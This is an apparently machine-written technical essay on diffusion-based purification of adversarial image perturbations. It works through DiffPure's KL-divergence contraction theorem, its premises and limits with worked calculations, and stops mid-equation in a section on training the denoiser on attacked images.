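# Why forward diffusion noise should wash out adversarial perturbations, and where the argument stops

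## Background: adversarial images, diffusion models and the argument in outline

Diffusion purification is a defence for image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "lorry". It is meant to remove adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err. The defender adds random noise to an incoming picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network that turns noise into realistic images), and then runs the classifier. The usual justification rests on a theorem that adding the same kind of noise to clean and attacked images makes the two populations harder to tell apart. Several steps lie between this theorem and the seemingly natural conclusion that denoising an attacked image should give back something close to a clean one, which the classifier gets right. It helps to write down all the steps before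 testing any of them.

### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

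A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of why such small changes can have a large effect. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker can shift every value by a small amount b, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This raises the sum by b·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with n, even though the shift per pixel stays the same. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. For a colour image of 32×32 pixels, n is 3,072, and if all weights have the same size, the aligned shift moves the sum about 55 times as far as a typical random one (own arithmetic, n divided by √n). The direction of a perturbation thus matters far more than its size, which is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a weaker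 perturbation chosen by an attacker.

Let x be an image and y its correct label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standardised public benchmark, defines a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector δ from an allowed set for which the classifier's top answer on x + δ is not y. The allowed set must be small enough that y is still the correct label for x + δ, since otherwise the changed answer might not be a mistake. The limit on the size of δ is called the budget.

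Three budgets are common. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues set an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps, whereas one that uses the full ℓ∞ budget everywhere has length 1.74 (own arithmetic). On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. RobustBench, which uses these budgets, is still the most widely used standardised benchmark according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

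Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, an image would count only if the classifier classified it correctly under every allowed perturbation, but this is generally intractable to compute. Published figures from attacks are therefore upper bounds on the ideal value, and a better attack can only lower them.

### Noising and denoising an image

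The standard defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the classifier's training data. Purification instead cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. According to *NAPPure* (2025), the common idea is that attacked images lie off the data manifold, the thin region of the space of all pixel patterns where real pictures lie, and that a generative model can bring them back. Earlier purifiers used models such as generative adversarial networks, but diffusion models are now the mainstream choice.

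A diffusion model comes with two processes. The forward process needs no learning. It shrinks the image a little and adds Gaussian noise:

x(t) = √α(t)·x + √(1−α(t))·ε

Here ε is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, independent for every colour value, and t runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (practically pure noise). The function α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Its usual schedule has 1,000 small steps, with a noise variance per step that rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 (Lee and Kim, 2023, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*). A purifier stops well before the end. The table gives the amounts of noise, calculated here from that schedule, at the stopping points that DiffPure, the best-known purifier, uses against the three budgets.

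| Data and budget | Stopping point t* | Image multiplied by √α(t*) | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.969 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.322 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.887 | 0.461 |

Diffusion models of this family usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles a perturbation of 8/255 to about 0.063. At t* = 0.1 the forward process shrinks that to 0.059, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.322, more than five times as large (own arithmetic). This is what the phrase "drowning out the perturbation" refers to. But the comparison is for a single colour value, and a perturbation is a pattern across all 3,072 values in the image.

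Only the reverse process needs training. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) builds it on Anderson's 1982 result that a diffusion run backwards in time is also a diffusion, and that the only unknown term in its equation is the score. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images, ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of clean images after noising to time t. For every noisy image, it gives the direction of pixel change that raises the image's probability density fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as indicating how to nudge samples toward more likely regions.

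There is a more concrete way to read it. By a formula in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), the score at a noisy image x equals

(√α(t)·E[x₀ | x] − x) / (1−α(t)),

where E[x₀ | x] is the average of all the clean images x₀ that could have produced x, each weighted by how likely it is to have done so. So the score points from the noisy image to a slightly shrunken version of the best guess at the clean one.

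Suppose every image is a single pixel, either black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, and noise at t = 0.1 has produced the value 0.6. The original pixel is then far more likely to have been white, so the best guess is +1 and the score is (0.947 − 0.6)/0.104, or about 3.3, which points towards white. At a noisy value of exactly 0, black and white are equally likely, so the best guess and the score are both 0 (own arithmetic).

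For real photographs nobody can write the score down. A network learns to estimate it by least squares, from noisy copies of clean training images for which the added noise is on record. No attacked images enter the training. With the estimate s in hand, one common form of the reverse step is

x_{i−1} = (x_i + β_i·s(x_i, i)) / √(1−β_i) + √β_i·z,

where β_i is the noise variance of step i and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The step moves the image a little way along the score, undoes a little of the shrinking, and adds a small amount of new randomness. Song and colleagues start from pure noise at t = 1 and repeat such steps down to 0, which produces a new picture. Someone who starts from a half-noised photograph instead gets a picture that keeps some of the photograph, and because of z the result differs from run to run.

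### Two measures of how far apart distributions are

The argument for purification concerns populations of images, so it requires a measure of distance between populations. Let p be the clean distribution, from which unaltered images are drawn, and q the attacked distribution, produced by running an attack on each image drawn from p. Noising to time t turns p and q into p_t and q_t.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short, is the expected log ratio of the two densities, with the expectation taken under the first:

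KL(p‖q) = E_p[ log p(x) − log q(x) ].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(p‖q) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), which is 0.51 nats. We can read this as the average evidence each toss of the fair coin provides against the coin being the biased one. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the coins gives 0.37 nats. It is zero only if the distributions are equal. It has no upper bound, and it is infinite if an outcome that can happen under p is impossible under q.

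Total variation is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it always lies between 0 and 1. For the coins, "heads" has probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.9 under the other, and no event has a larger difference, so the total variation is 0.4. For images, the event can be "the classifier outputs 'dog'". If the total variation between two populations of images is 0.02, the rates at which a fixed classifier outputs "dog" on them can differ by at most two percentage points.

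### DiffPure

DiffPure, the defence introduced by Nie, Guo and colleagues in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), gave this line of work its theorem. It takes an image, perturbed or not, and applies the forward process up to a purification time t*. It then runs the reverse process from t* back to 0 using an existing diffusion model for that kind of image, in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 means a hundred denoising steps. An ordinary classifier, with no special training against attacks, labels the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining when a new attack appears, which Nie and colleagues consider the main advantage over adversarial training. They reported state-of-the-art robust accuracy, about 71% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget with one standard classifier. In 2023, Lee and Kim reduced that figure to about 47% with a stronger attack.

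### The argument as five premises

Nie and colleagues hypothesize that noise should remove an adversarial perturbation early and the dog later. They regard the perturbation as a small local structure added to the image, and the forward process as gradually removing local structure. Their theorem about p and q supports the claim that the perturbation gets "washed out". Lee and Kim repeat the argument in much the same form, as do Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) in *NADD*, a more recent purifier that works with larger amounts of noise. The argument has five premises.

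1. Noise brings the clean and attacked distributions closer: the divergence between p_t and q_t falls as t grows.
2. At some time t* the two are close enough that a noisy attacked image is, for practical purposes, a noisy clean image.
3. Denoising from t* then gives clean-like images, ones that could have come from p.
4. The classifier handles clean-like images correctly.
5. The time t* is small enough to keep the class, so a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog after purification.

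The conclusion is that the classifier labels a purified attacked image with the class of the original.

Nie and colleagues prove Premise 1, the theorem that the rate of change of KL(p_t‖q_t) is never positive and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The theorem requires both densities to be smooth and to fall off quickly far from the data. The proof tracks how each density spreads out under the noise. It places no condition on the kind of attack behind q, so it covers ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ2 perturbations and attacks not yet invented, as long as the densities meet those two requirements.

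Premise 2 is part mathematics and part assumption. Nie and colleagues infer from the theorem that, for a chosen tolerance, there is a smallest t* at which the divergence drops below it. Such a time exists for any reasonable tolerance, because both populations are almost pure noise near t = 1. The assumption is that the divergence meets a useful tolerance at a t* small enough for a purifier to use, which for DiffPure means values such as 0.1.

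Premise 3 is an assumption. A related theorem shows that the reverse process returns the clean distribution if it uses the exact score and starts from clean images with added noise. Song and colleagues rely on this result to generate images. The theorem does not cover a purifier under attack, which uses a learned score and starts from attacked images with added noise. When Nguyen and colleagues restate the argument, they say the conclusion follows "given a well-trained diffusion model".

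The fourth premise is an assumption about the classifier, which does not appear in the theorem. Ordinary test accuracy supports this assumption, since a standard classifier does well on images from the clean distribution.

Premise 5 is also an assumption. Nie and colleagues' second theorem gives an upper bound on the pixel distance between the purified image and the clean original, but this doesn't guarantee that the class is preserved. The bound grows with t*, and they take this as a reason to keep t* small. More noise makes premise 2 easier to satisfy and premise 5 harder, so they expect a "sweet spot" at an intermediate t*.

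## Why added noise brings any two distributions closer, and by how much

Premise 1 is the only one of the five with a full proof. The proof is short. It shows that noise brings the clean and attacked distributions together, and it gives an exact formula for how fast. The formula lets us calculate how close they are at t* = 0.1, which varies enormously with the kind of difference the attack made.

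### Theorem 3.1, step by step

Nie and colleagues write the forward process in continuous time. Over a short time dt, an image x changes by

dx = f(x,t) dt + g(t) dw.

Here dw is fresh Gaussian noise with variance dt in every colour value, g(t) sets its strength, and f is the drift, the non-random part of the movement. In DiffPure the drift is −½β(t)x, which pulls every image towards mid-grey, and g² equals the noise rate β(t). Theorem 3.1 states that if one run starts from p and another from q, then d/dt KL(p_t‖q_t) ≤ 0, with equality only when p_t = q_t.

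The first step is to describe how a whole density moves when every point in it follows the equation above. This is the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(f p_t) + ½g² ∇²p_t.

The first term carries the density along the drift and the second spreads it out. Because ∇p_t equals p_t ∇log p_t, both terms fit into one:

∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(p_t v_p), with v_p = f − ½g² ∇log p_t.

So the density behaves like a fluid with velocity v_p. The noise pushes it away from high-density regions, against the score. The attacked density obeys the same equation with velocity v_q, which has the same f but a different score.

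Next, differentiate the KL divergence under the integral sign:

d/dt KL(p_t‖q_t) = ∫ (∂p_t/∂t) log(p_t/q_t) dx + ∫ (∂p_t/∂t) dx − ∫ (p_t/q_t)(∂q_t/∂t) dx.

The middle integral is zero, since the total probability is always 1. (DiffPure's appendix has a plus sign before the last term. This is a slip that does not affect the result, and Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, have the correct minus sign in the same derivation.)

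Now put the two fluid equations into the first and last integrals and integrate by parts. This moves the derivative from the flow onto the other factor. It also produces a boundary term infinitely far from the data, which vanishes if the densities fall off fast enough. What remains is

d/dt KL(p_t‖q_t) = ∫ p_t (v_p − v_q)·∇log(p_t/q_t) dx.

In v_p − v_q the drift cancels, which leaves −½g² times the difference of the two scores. The factor ∇log(p_t/q_t) is that same difference. Therefore

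d/dt KL(p_t‖q_t) = −½g²(t) · E‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖²,

where the average runs over noisy clean images x. This average is the Fisher divergence, the mean squared difference between the two scores. It cannot be negative. If it is zero, the scores agree everywhere, so the log densities differ by a constant, and that constant must be zero because both densities integrate to 1.

Because f cancels, all of the contraction comes from the noise and none from the shrinking of the image. The shrinking has no effect because multiplying both populations by the same factor would undo it. The algebra works for any drift that the two populations share, including a denoiser's.

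The formula is much older than diffusion models. It derives from de Bruijn's identity, which *Fluctuation and dissipation in memoryless open quantum evolutions* (2021) describes as fundamental in classical information theory. The identity relates the rate at which noise changes a signal's entropy to the signal's Fisher information, the mean squared score. *Phase space gradient of dissipated work and information* (2013) gives the version for two distributions that spread under the same heat equation, which is noise without drift. *de Bruijn-type identity for systems with flux* (2013) adds a drift. The results of *Information and estimation in Fokker-Planck channels* (2017) imply that a drift can reduce the entropy of a single distribution, but the divergence between two distributions still falls at the rate set by the Fisher divergence. Nie and colleagues cite Barron's 1986 paper on entropy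 and the central limit theorem for the original identity, and follow Lyu (2009) and a 2021 paper by Song, Durkan, Murray and Ermon on training diffusion models for the extension to two distributions.

### A shorter proof

The data-processing inequality gives the same conclusion without calculus. Noising applies the same random map to an image whether it came from p or q, and such a map cannot increase the divergence between two distributions.

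Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, a purifier that repeats short rounds of noising and denoising, prove the theorem in this way for diffusion models with separate steps. They use the chain rule for KL divergence: the divergence between two distributions of pairs equals the divergence for one member of the pair plus the average divergence for the other member given the first. Take the pair made of an image before a noising step, x_i, and after it, x_{i+1}, and apply the rule in both orders. One order gives KL(p_i‖q_i) plus zero, since the step adds the same noise whatever the source. The other order gives the remaining divergence plus a second term. Equating them,

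KL(p_i‖q_i) = KL(p_{i+1}‖q_{i+1}) + KL( p(x_i | x_{i+1}) ‖ q(x_i | x_{i+1}) ).

The last term cannot be negative, so the divergence cannot rise. This term is exactly the amount of divergence that a step removes. Suppose two observers see the same noisy image. One believes it came from the clean population, the other believes it came from the attacked one, and each infers a probability distribution over what the image was before the step. The amount removed is the average divergence between those two distributions.

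The fair coin and the 90% coin, which are 0.511 nats apart, illustrate this. If the noise is a reporter who gives the wrong result 20% of the time, reports of heads have probabilities 0.5 and 0.74, and the divergence falls to 0.131 nats. After a report of heads, an observer who assumes the fair coin assigns an 80% probability to the coin having landed heads, and an observer who assumes the biased coin assigns 97%. After a report of tails, those probabilities are 20% and 69%. The average divergence between the two observers' beliefs is 0.380 nats, which is exactly the amount lost (own arithmetic).

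This proof doesn't require smooth densities, and the inequality also holds for total variation. The proof applies to any kind of noise, and also to blurring, cropping, or a program that replaces every picture with a grey square. That program reduces the divergence to zero but is useless as a defence, so contraction alone is not evidence that a defence works.

### What the proof needs

Theorem 3.1 requires each density times its score to go to zero far from the data. For images, this condition and the required smoothness need almost no extra assumptions. Pixel values lie in a bounded range, so for every t above 0 both distributions are averages of Gaussians with centres in a bounded region. Such densities are smooth and positive everywhere, and their tails fall off much faster than the scores and the log ratio grow.

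At t = 0, however, KL(p‖q) is infinite if there are clean images in a region to which q gives no probability. This happens if real photographs fill only a thin set in the space of pixel patterns and the attack moves every one of them off it. The theorem then describes a fall from infinity. The divergence can fall for a long time and still be very large, so its value at t* matters a great deal.

The argument also requires that the noise have the same distribution for both populations and not depend on the image, and that q be one fixed distribution for the whole run. A defender who raises t* from 0.1 to 0.2 moves along the curve for one q, but an attacker who knows of the change can prepare a different q with its own curve.

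The proof places no condition on the attack and doesn't use the classifier or the labels. The divergence would fall in the same way if p and q were distributions of dog pictures and lorry pictures. So the theorem cannot show that noise removes adversarial perturbations sooner than other differences between images.

### Thin and wide directions

The usual 1,000-step schedule corresponds to β(t) = 0.1 + 19.9t, which gives α(0.1) = 0.896. As before, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.322 and pixel values run from −1 to 1.

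Consider a single direction in the space of images, which might be overall brightness or some fine pattern of light and dark pixels. Suppose that clean images have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ along it, and that the attack shifts every image by Δ. Then the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). The forward process shrinks the shift to √α·Δ and changes the variance to ασ² + 1 − α, so that

KL(p_t‖q_t) = αΔ² / (2(ασ² + 1 − α)).

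For a shift of 0.1, the results are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Standard deviation of the data along the direction | KL before noise (nats) | KL at t* = 0.1 (nats) | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.043 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 90% |

In the first row, the clean images hardly vary along the direction, so a shift of 0.1 is ten standard deviations and easy to detect. Adding noise reduces the total variation from almost 1 to 0.12, so this is the case that fits the phrase "washed out".

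In the last row, the clean images vary widely, and the attacked images are already within the normal range. The divergence starts small, and noise barely changes it. To hide the shift better, the noise would have to far exceed the natural variation along the same direction, and that variation may include whatever separates one class from another.

The formula from the theorem explains the contrast. Let v be the variance along the direction at time t. The two scores differ by the shift divided by v, so the Fisher divergence is 2/v times the KL divergence, and the KL divergence falls at a relative rate of β/v, which is very fast when v is small. In the thin direction, the KL divergence loses half of its 50 nats by t = 0.0009, within the first of DiffPure's hundred steps. But the noise also widens the distribution, so v soon approaches 0.1 and the decay slows. In the wide direction, v is 1 throughout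 and the KL divergence falls in proportion to α (own arithmetic).

An image has many directions, and KL divergences add across independent ones. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation as long as about 1,200 perpendicular shifts of 0.1 combined. At 0.043 nats each, these shifts give a total KL divergence of 52 nats.

### No rate that holds for every pair

Information theorists measure how much divergence a noisy channel is guaranteed to remove with its contraction coefficient, the largest possible ratio of the divergence after the noise to the divergence before it, over all pairs of distributions. If the coefficient at t* = 0.1 were 0.5, a defender would know that the noise removes at least half of the divergence between any p and q. A coefficient of 1 means that no fixed fractional reduction is guaranteed for all pairs.

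Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, give the coefficient for Gaussian noise. They start from the total variation between two Gaussians of equal spread whose centres are d standard deviations apart,

TV = 1 − 2Q(d/2),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. If all inputs lie in a bounded region, the coefficient for total variation is this expression with the largest possible distance put in for d. The coefficient for KL divergence cannot exceed it.

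For images, the bound is nearly useless. An all-black and an all-white picture of 32×32 pixels are about 111 apart in Euclidean length. At t* = 0.1, that distance is 326 standard deviations of the noise, and the coefficient is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ below 1 (own arithmetic). This figure is very pessimistic, because no attacker turns black pictures into white ones. But it shows that a useful rate has to come from facts about p and q, not from the noise alone.

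If only the average size of the inputs is limited, the coefficient is exactly 1. Polyanskiy and Wu prove this with two populations that differ only in a small fraction of their members, which sits at +a in one population and at −a in the other, where a is measured in standard deviations of the noise. Adding the noise multiplies the total variation between the populations by 1 − 2Q(a). For a = 5, this reduces it by only about six parts in ten million.

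When only the average input size is capped, noise can leave the total variation between two distributions almost unchanged in relative terms, but only if it was already close to zero. Otherwise, the rare distant inputs that distinguish the distributions would break the cap. Polyanskiy and Wu therefore replace the single coefficient with a curve that gives the largest possible total variation after the noise for each value before it. The value after the noise is always smaller for distributions that differ, so noise always destroys some information, but not a fixed share. In a chain of n noisy relays, information about the original message decays exponentially with n if every input is capped, but can decay as slowly as log log n / log n if only the average is capped.

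Better rates exist for well-behaved distributions. *Mixing Time of the Proximal Sampler in Relative Fisher Information* (2025) covers a process of the same type as the forward process, with a constant pull towards zero. In that process, the Fisher divergence eventually contracts, provided one of the two starting distributions is strongly log-concave. A strongly log-concave distribution has a single peak, and its log density curves downwards at least as sharply as some Gaussian's. The distribution of photographs in ten classes is unlikely to have this shape, and even the distribution of one-pixel black and white images doesn't, because it has two peaks.

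### One image and its attacked copy

Since no general rate is available, we can instead calculate the rate for the perturbations that the budget allows. In the simplest case, p consists only of a clean image x, and q only of its attacked copy x + δ. Wu and colleagues apply the KL formula to such a pair and conclude that the divergence between the two purified results falls with more noise and more rounds of purification.

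How far does it fall? After noising, x and x + δ become two Gaussians with the same variance 1 − α and with centres √α·δ apart, so

KL = α‖δ‖² / (2(1−α)).

A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255. On the scale from −1 to 1 it has a length of 3.48, which the forward process shrinks to 3.29 at t* = 0.1. The noise has a typical length of 17.85, over five times as much. Comparing these lengths overstates how well the noise hides the perturbation, because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and has a standard deviation of only 0.322 along each. The perturbation lies along a single direction, where it amounts to 10.2 standard deviations, and the divergence is 52 nats (own arithmetic).

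The perturbation has the same advantage over noise here as it has against a classifier. It shifts each colour value by only 0.18 of a standard deviation, but because the shifts are aligned, their combined effect is 55 times larger, or about 10 standard deviations.

An observer who knows both x and δ can test whether a noisy image came from the attacked copy. The observer subtracts the shrunken clean image from the noisy one, measures how far the remainder extends along δ, and answers "attacked" if that is more than half of the expected shift. The next table gives the divergence for the same perturbation at several diffusion times, and how often the test is wrong when clean and attacked copies are equally common (own arithmetic).

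| Time t | Image multiplied by √α(t) | KL (nats) | Shift in standard deviations of the noise | Errors of the ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 55,000 | 332 | practically none |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 3,030 | 78 | practically none |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 52 | 10.2 | 1 in 6 million |
| 0.3 | 0.630 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 49.5% |

From t = 0.001 to t = 0.1 the divergence falls by a factor of about a thousand, as the theorem requires, but the two noisy images are still almost perfectly distinguishable. Reducing their total variation distance to 0.02 would require t = 0.92, where the image keeps only 1.4% of its contrast and the noise is at nearly full strength (own arithmetic).

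DiffPure's other settings give similar results. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, at t* = 0.075, the shift is 3.9 standard deviations, the divergence is 7.6 nats, and the total variation is 0.95. The ImageNet setting has half the ℓ∞ budget and more noise, at t* = 0.15, but many more pixels. For an input of 224×224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the full budget gives a shift of 23 standard deviations and a divergence of 275 nats (own arithmetic). The perturbation adds up over more pixels in a larger image, and the extra noise does not compensate for this.

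### From one image to the population

Theorem 3.1 is about populations, and a population-level divergence can be much smaller than the single-image one. The chain rule connects them. Draw a clean image x, attack it, and add noise. Compare the pair (x, noisy clean copy) with the pair (x, noisy attacked copy). Since x has the same distribution in both, the divergence between the pairs is just the average single-image divergence. Now discard x and keep only the noisy copies. By the data-processing inequality this cannot increase the divergence, and so

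KL(p_t‖q_t) ≤ α·E‖δ‖² / (2(1−α)).

At t* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.3 times the mean squared length of the perturbations, or at most 52 nats under the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

The bound's tightness depends on the direction of the shift. For a shift of 0.1, the bound is 0.0432 nats. The true value matches it to three digits along the thin direction, but is only 0.0045 nats, about a tenth of the bound, along the wide direction. Clean images vary more along the wide direction, so an attacked image is more likely to resemble other clean images there. In the extreme case, an attack swaps pairs of images that lie within the budget of each other. Every image then changes, but the clean and attacked populations are identical at every t.

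The divergence also depends on how much the perturbations vary from image to image. Suppose clean images do not vary in the fine detail that the attack alters. If the attack adds the same full-budget pattern to every image, the population-level divergence at t* = 0.1 is the full 52 nats. If the sign of the change at each colour value is instead chosen at random, independently and with equal probability, for every image, the attacked population has no consistent shift, only slightly more spread, and the divergence is about 0.85 nats (own arithmetic). Real attacks choose the signs to suit the classifier and the image, so their perturbations are neither identical nor random, and these assumptions do not determine where in this range their divergence falls.

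The theorem's formula suggests a way to estimate KL(p_t‖q_t) at t*. One could train a second diffusion model on attacked images, take the mean squared difference between its score and the ordinary model's at each noise level, and integrate ½β(t) times this difference from t* to 1. The result would equal the KL divergence at t*, apart from a remainder below 0.0003 nats at t = 1 and any error from the two learned scores. This estimate would directly test premise 2, at least for the attack that produced the training images.

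For a particular picture, though, the single-image divergence is what matters. When A and B are swapped, the population-level divergence is zero, but a classifier given B instead of A can still give the wrong answer. A small single-image divergence would guarantee that the probability of every possible answer changes little, whatever the denoiser and the classifier do with the noisy image.

A large divergence between the noisy clean and noisy attacked images does not show that purification will fail. The ideal test for telling them apart uses the clean image and the perturbation to measure along exactly the right direction. A purifier and classifier have neither, and they compute something else. With a shift of 10 standard deviations, a classifier that errs on 5% of the noisy copies of a clean image could, in the worst case, err on practically all noisy copies of the attacked one, but the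 calculation does not imply that an actual classifier does. DiffPure still classified about 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, at a noise level where the divergence alone guarantees almost nothing against a full-budget perturbation.

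## From closer noisy distributions to clean-looking images

Premise 3 is that denoising turns noisy attacked images into clean-like ones. This can mean that the purified images, as a population, have nearly the distribution p, or that each purified image is close to the original the attacker started from. The mathematics supports the population claim wherever premise 2 holds. It doesn't support the claim about individual images, which measurements contradict.

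### The reverse process keeps the contraction

Treat the whole reverse process from t* to 0 as one random map R, which takes a noisy image and returns a denoised one. With the exact score, R turns p_t* back into p. Now apply R to the noisy attacked images as well, and call the distribution of the results r. Both populations pass through the same random map, so the data-processing inequality gives

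KL(p‖r) = KL(R(p_t*)‖R(q_t*)) ≤ KL(p_t*‖q_t*).

Denoising cannot bring back a difference that the noise has removed, so the purified attacked images are at least as close to p as the noisy attacked images were to the noisy clean ones.

The two sides are equal when the reverse process loses no information. Diffusion models also have a deterministic reverse process, which Nie and colleagues tried as a variant of DiffPure. It sends different noisy images to different outputs, so running it backwards would recover every noisy image exactly, and the divergence is unchanged. DiffPure's standard reverse process adds fresh noise at every step, which reduces the divergence further.

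### The cost of a learned score

A real purifier has only a network's estimate s of the score. Over a short time dt, a reverse step draws from a Gaussian with variance β dt, and a score error of length e moves the centre of that Gaussian by β·e·dt. The formula for two Gaussians of equal variance then gives a divergence of ½β·e²·dt. By the chain rule these contributions add up along the path, on top of the divergence at the start:

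KL(p‖r) ≤ KL(p_t*‖q_t*) + ½ ∫₀^t* β(t) · E‖∇log p_t(x) − s(x,t)‖² dt.

The error is averaged over clean images with noise added. Training minimises this same average, so the bound depends on a quantity the defender has already tried to make small. The formula leaves out the error from taking steps of finite size.

The network's error has to be very small, though. If the network estimates the noise in a 32×32 image equally accurately at every t from 0.001 to 0.1, its estimate can deviate from the ideal one by only about 1% of the noise's standard deviation per colour value before the extra term reaches 1 nat (own arithmetic). The limit is this tight because the errors of all 3,072 colour values add up, just as the attacker's small shifts do.

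The bound has no term for the network's errors on noisy attacked images, even though the network is never trained on attacked images. If the divergence at t* is small, few noisy attacked images lie where noisy clean images are rare, so errors there do little harm. If the divergence is large, the bound is useless anyway. For example, with a single image and a full-budget perturbation at t* = 0.1, one half of image space contains practically all noisy copies of the attacked image but only about one in 6 million noisy copies of the clean one. The network could be badly wrong in that half with almost no increase in its training loss, unless noisy copies of other clean images fill the same region.

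The derivation also works with the two populations swapped. The score error is then measured on the images the purifier processes as it denoises attacked inputs, and the training loss does not bound the error on those images.

### A plausible image instead of the original

Even a perfect score would not make the denoiser return the original. With the exact score, the reverse process has the same distribution as the forward process run backwards. Starting from a particular noisy image x, it therefore draws its output from the posterior, the distribution of clean images x₀ given that noising produced x:

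p(x₀ | x) ∝ p(x₀) · exp( −‖x − √α·x₀‖² / (2(1−α)) ).

The factor p(x₀) favours images that are common in the clean population. The exponential favours images that need little noise to explain x.

In the earlier example of black (−1) and white (+1) one-pixel images, suppose noise at t = 0.1 has produced the value 0.1. The ideal denoiser returns white 86% of the time and black 14%. It never returns grey, even though the posterior mean is 0.72, a light grey (own arithmetic).

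The posterior assigns zero probability to any image that p cannot produce. An ideal denoiser therefore returns an image from the clean population for any input, attacked or not. If an attacker moves a black pixel from −1 to −0.94, the denoiser returns a pixel of exactly −1 in nearly every run. Each output is plausible, even when the divergence at t* is enormous. But a denoiser that receives only lorry-like noisy images will return only lorries, so the outputs as a group can still differ from the clean population.

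Even without an attack, a perfect denoiser that samples from the posterior changes the image. Given the noisy image, the original is one draw from the posterior and the output is a second, independent draw, so the mean squared distance between them is twice the posterior variance. The posterior mean would have half the mean squared distance from the original, but the average of many sharp images is usually blurred.

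For an attacked image, the result depends on the direction of the perturbation. In the Gaussian example, with standard deviation σ for clean images along one direction and a shift of Δ, exact denoising leaves a shift of

Δ · ασ² / (ασ² + 1 − α).

The table continues the example with Δ = 0.1 and t* = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

| Standard deviation of the data along the direction | Factor on the shift | Shift after purification | KL at t* (nats) | KL after purification (nats) |
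|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 | 0.043 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.0045 | 0.0040 |

The factor is also the share of the KL divergence that remains after the forward process, and the reverse process multiplies the remaining divergence by the same factor again. Purification removes the shift almost completely in the thin direction, because clean images hardly vary there and the denoiser removes any deviation as noise.

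In the wide direction, purification leaves 90% of the shift in every image. The shifted values are common among clean images, so the denoiser barely corrects them. Even so, the purified population is only 0.004 nats from the clean one, so Premise 3 is true here in the population sense.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, use a similar Gaussian model of images, with 40 wide directions (standard deviation 1) that stand for the data manifold and 3,032 thin ones (standard deviation 0.01). They find that following the score removes perturbations that point off the manifold and largely preserves those that point along it. A random perturbation with the full-budget length of 3.48 has a component of only about 0.40 along the wide directions (own arithmetic), so purification would remove most of it.

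### Training the denoiser on attacked images

DiffPure's denoiser treats every input as a clean image plus noise, but an attacked image also contains an adversarial perturbation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make this mismatch their main criticism of DiffPure in *ADBM*. They argue that clean and attacked images often remain noticeably different after noising, so a reverse process built for noisy clean images starts from the wrong distribution.

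Their remedy is to fine-tune the diffusion model so that its reverse process leads from noisy attacked images to clean ones. For each training image x₀, they compute a perturbation δ of at most 8/255 with a short attack on the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. They then train the network on mixtures of the form

x = √α(t)·x₀ + c(t)·δ + √(1−α(t))·ε,

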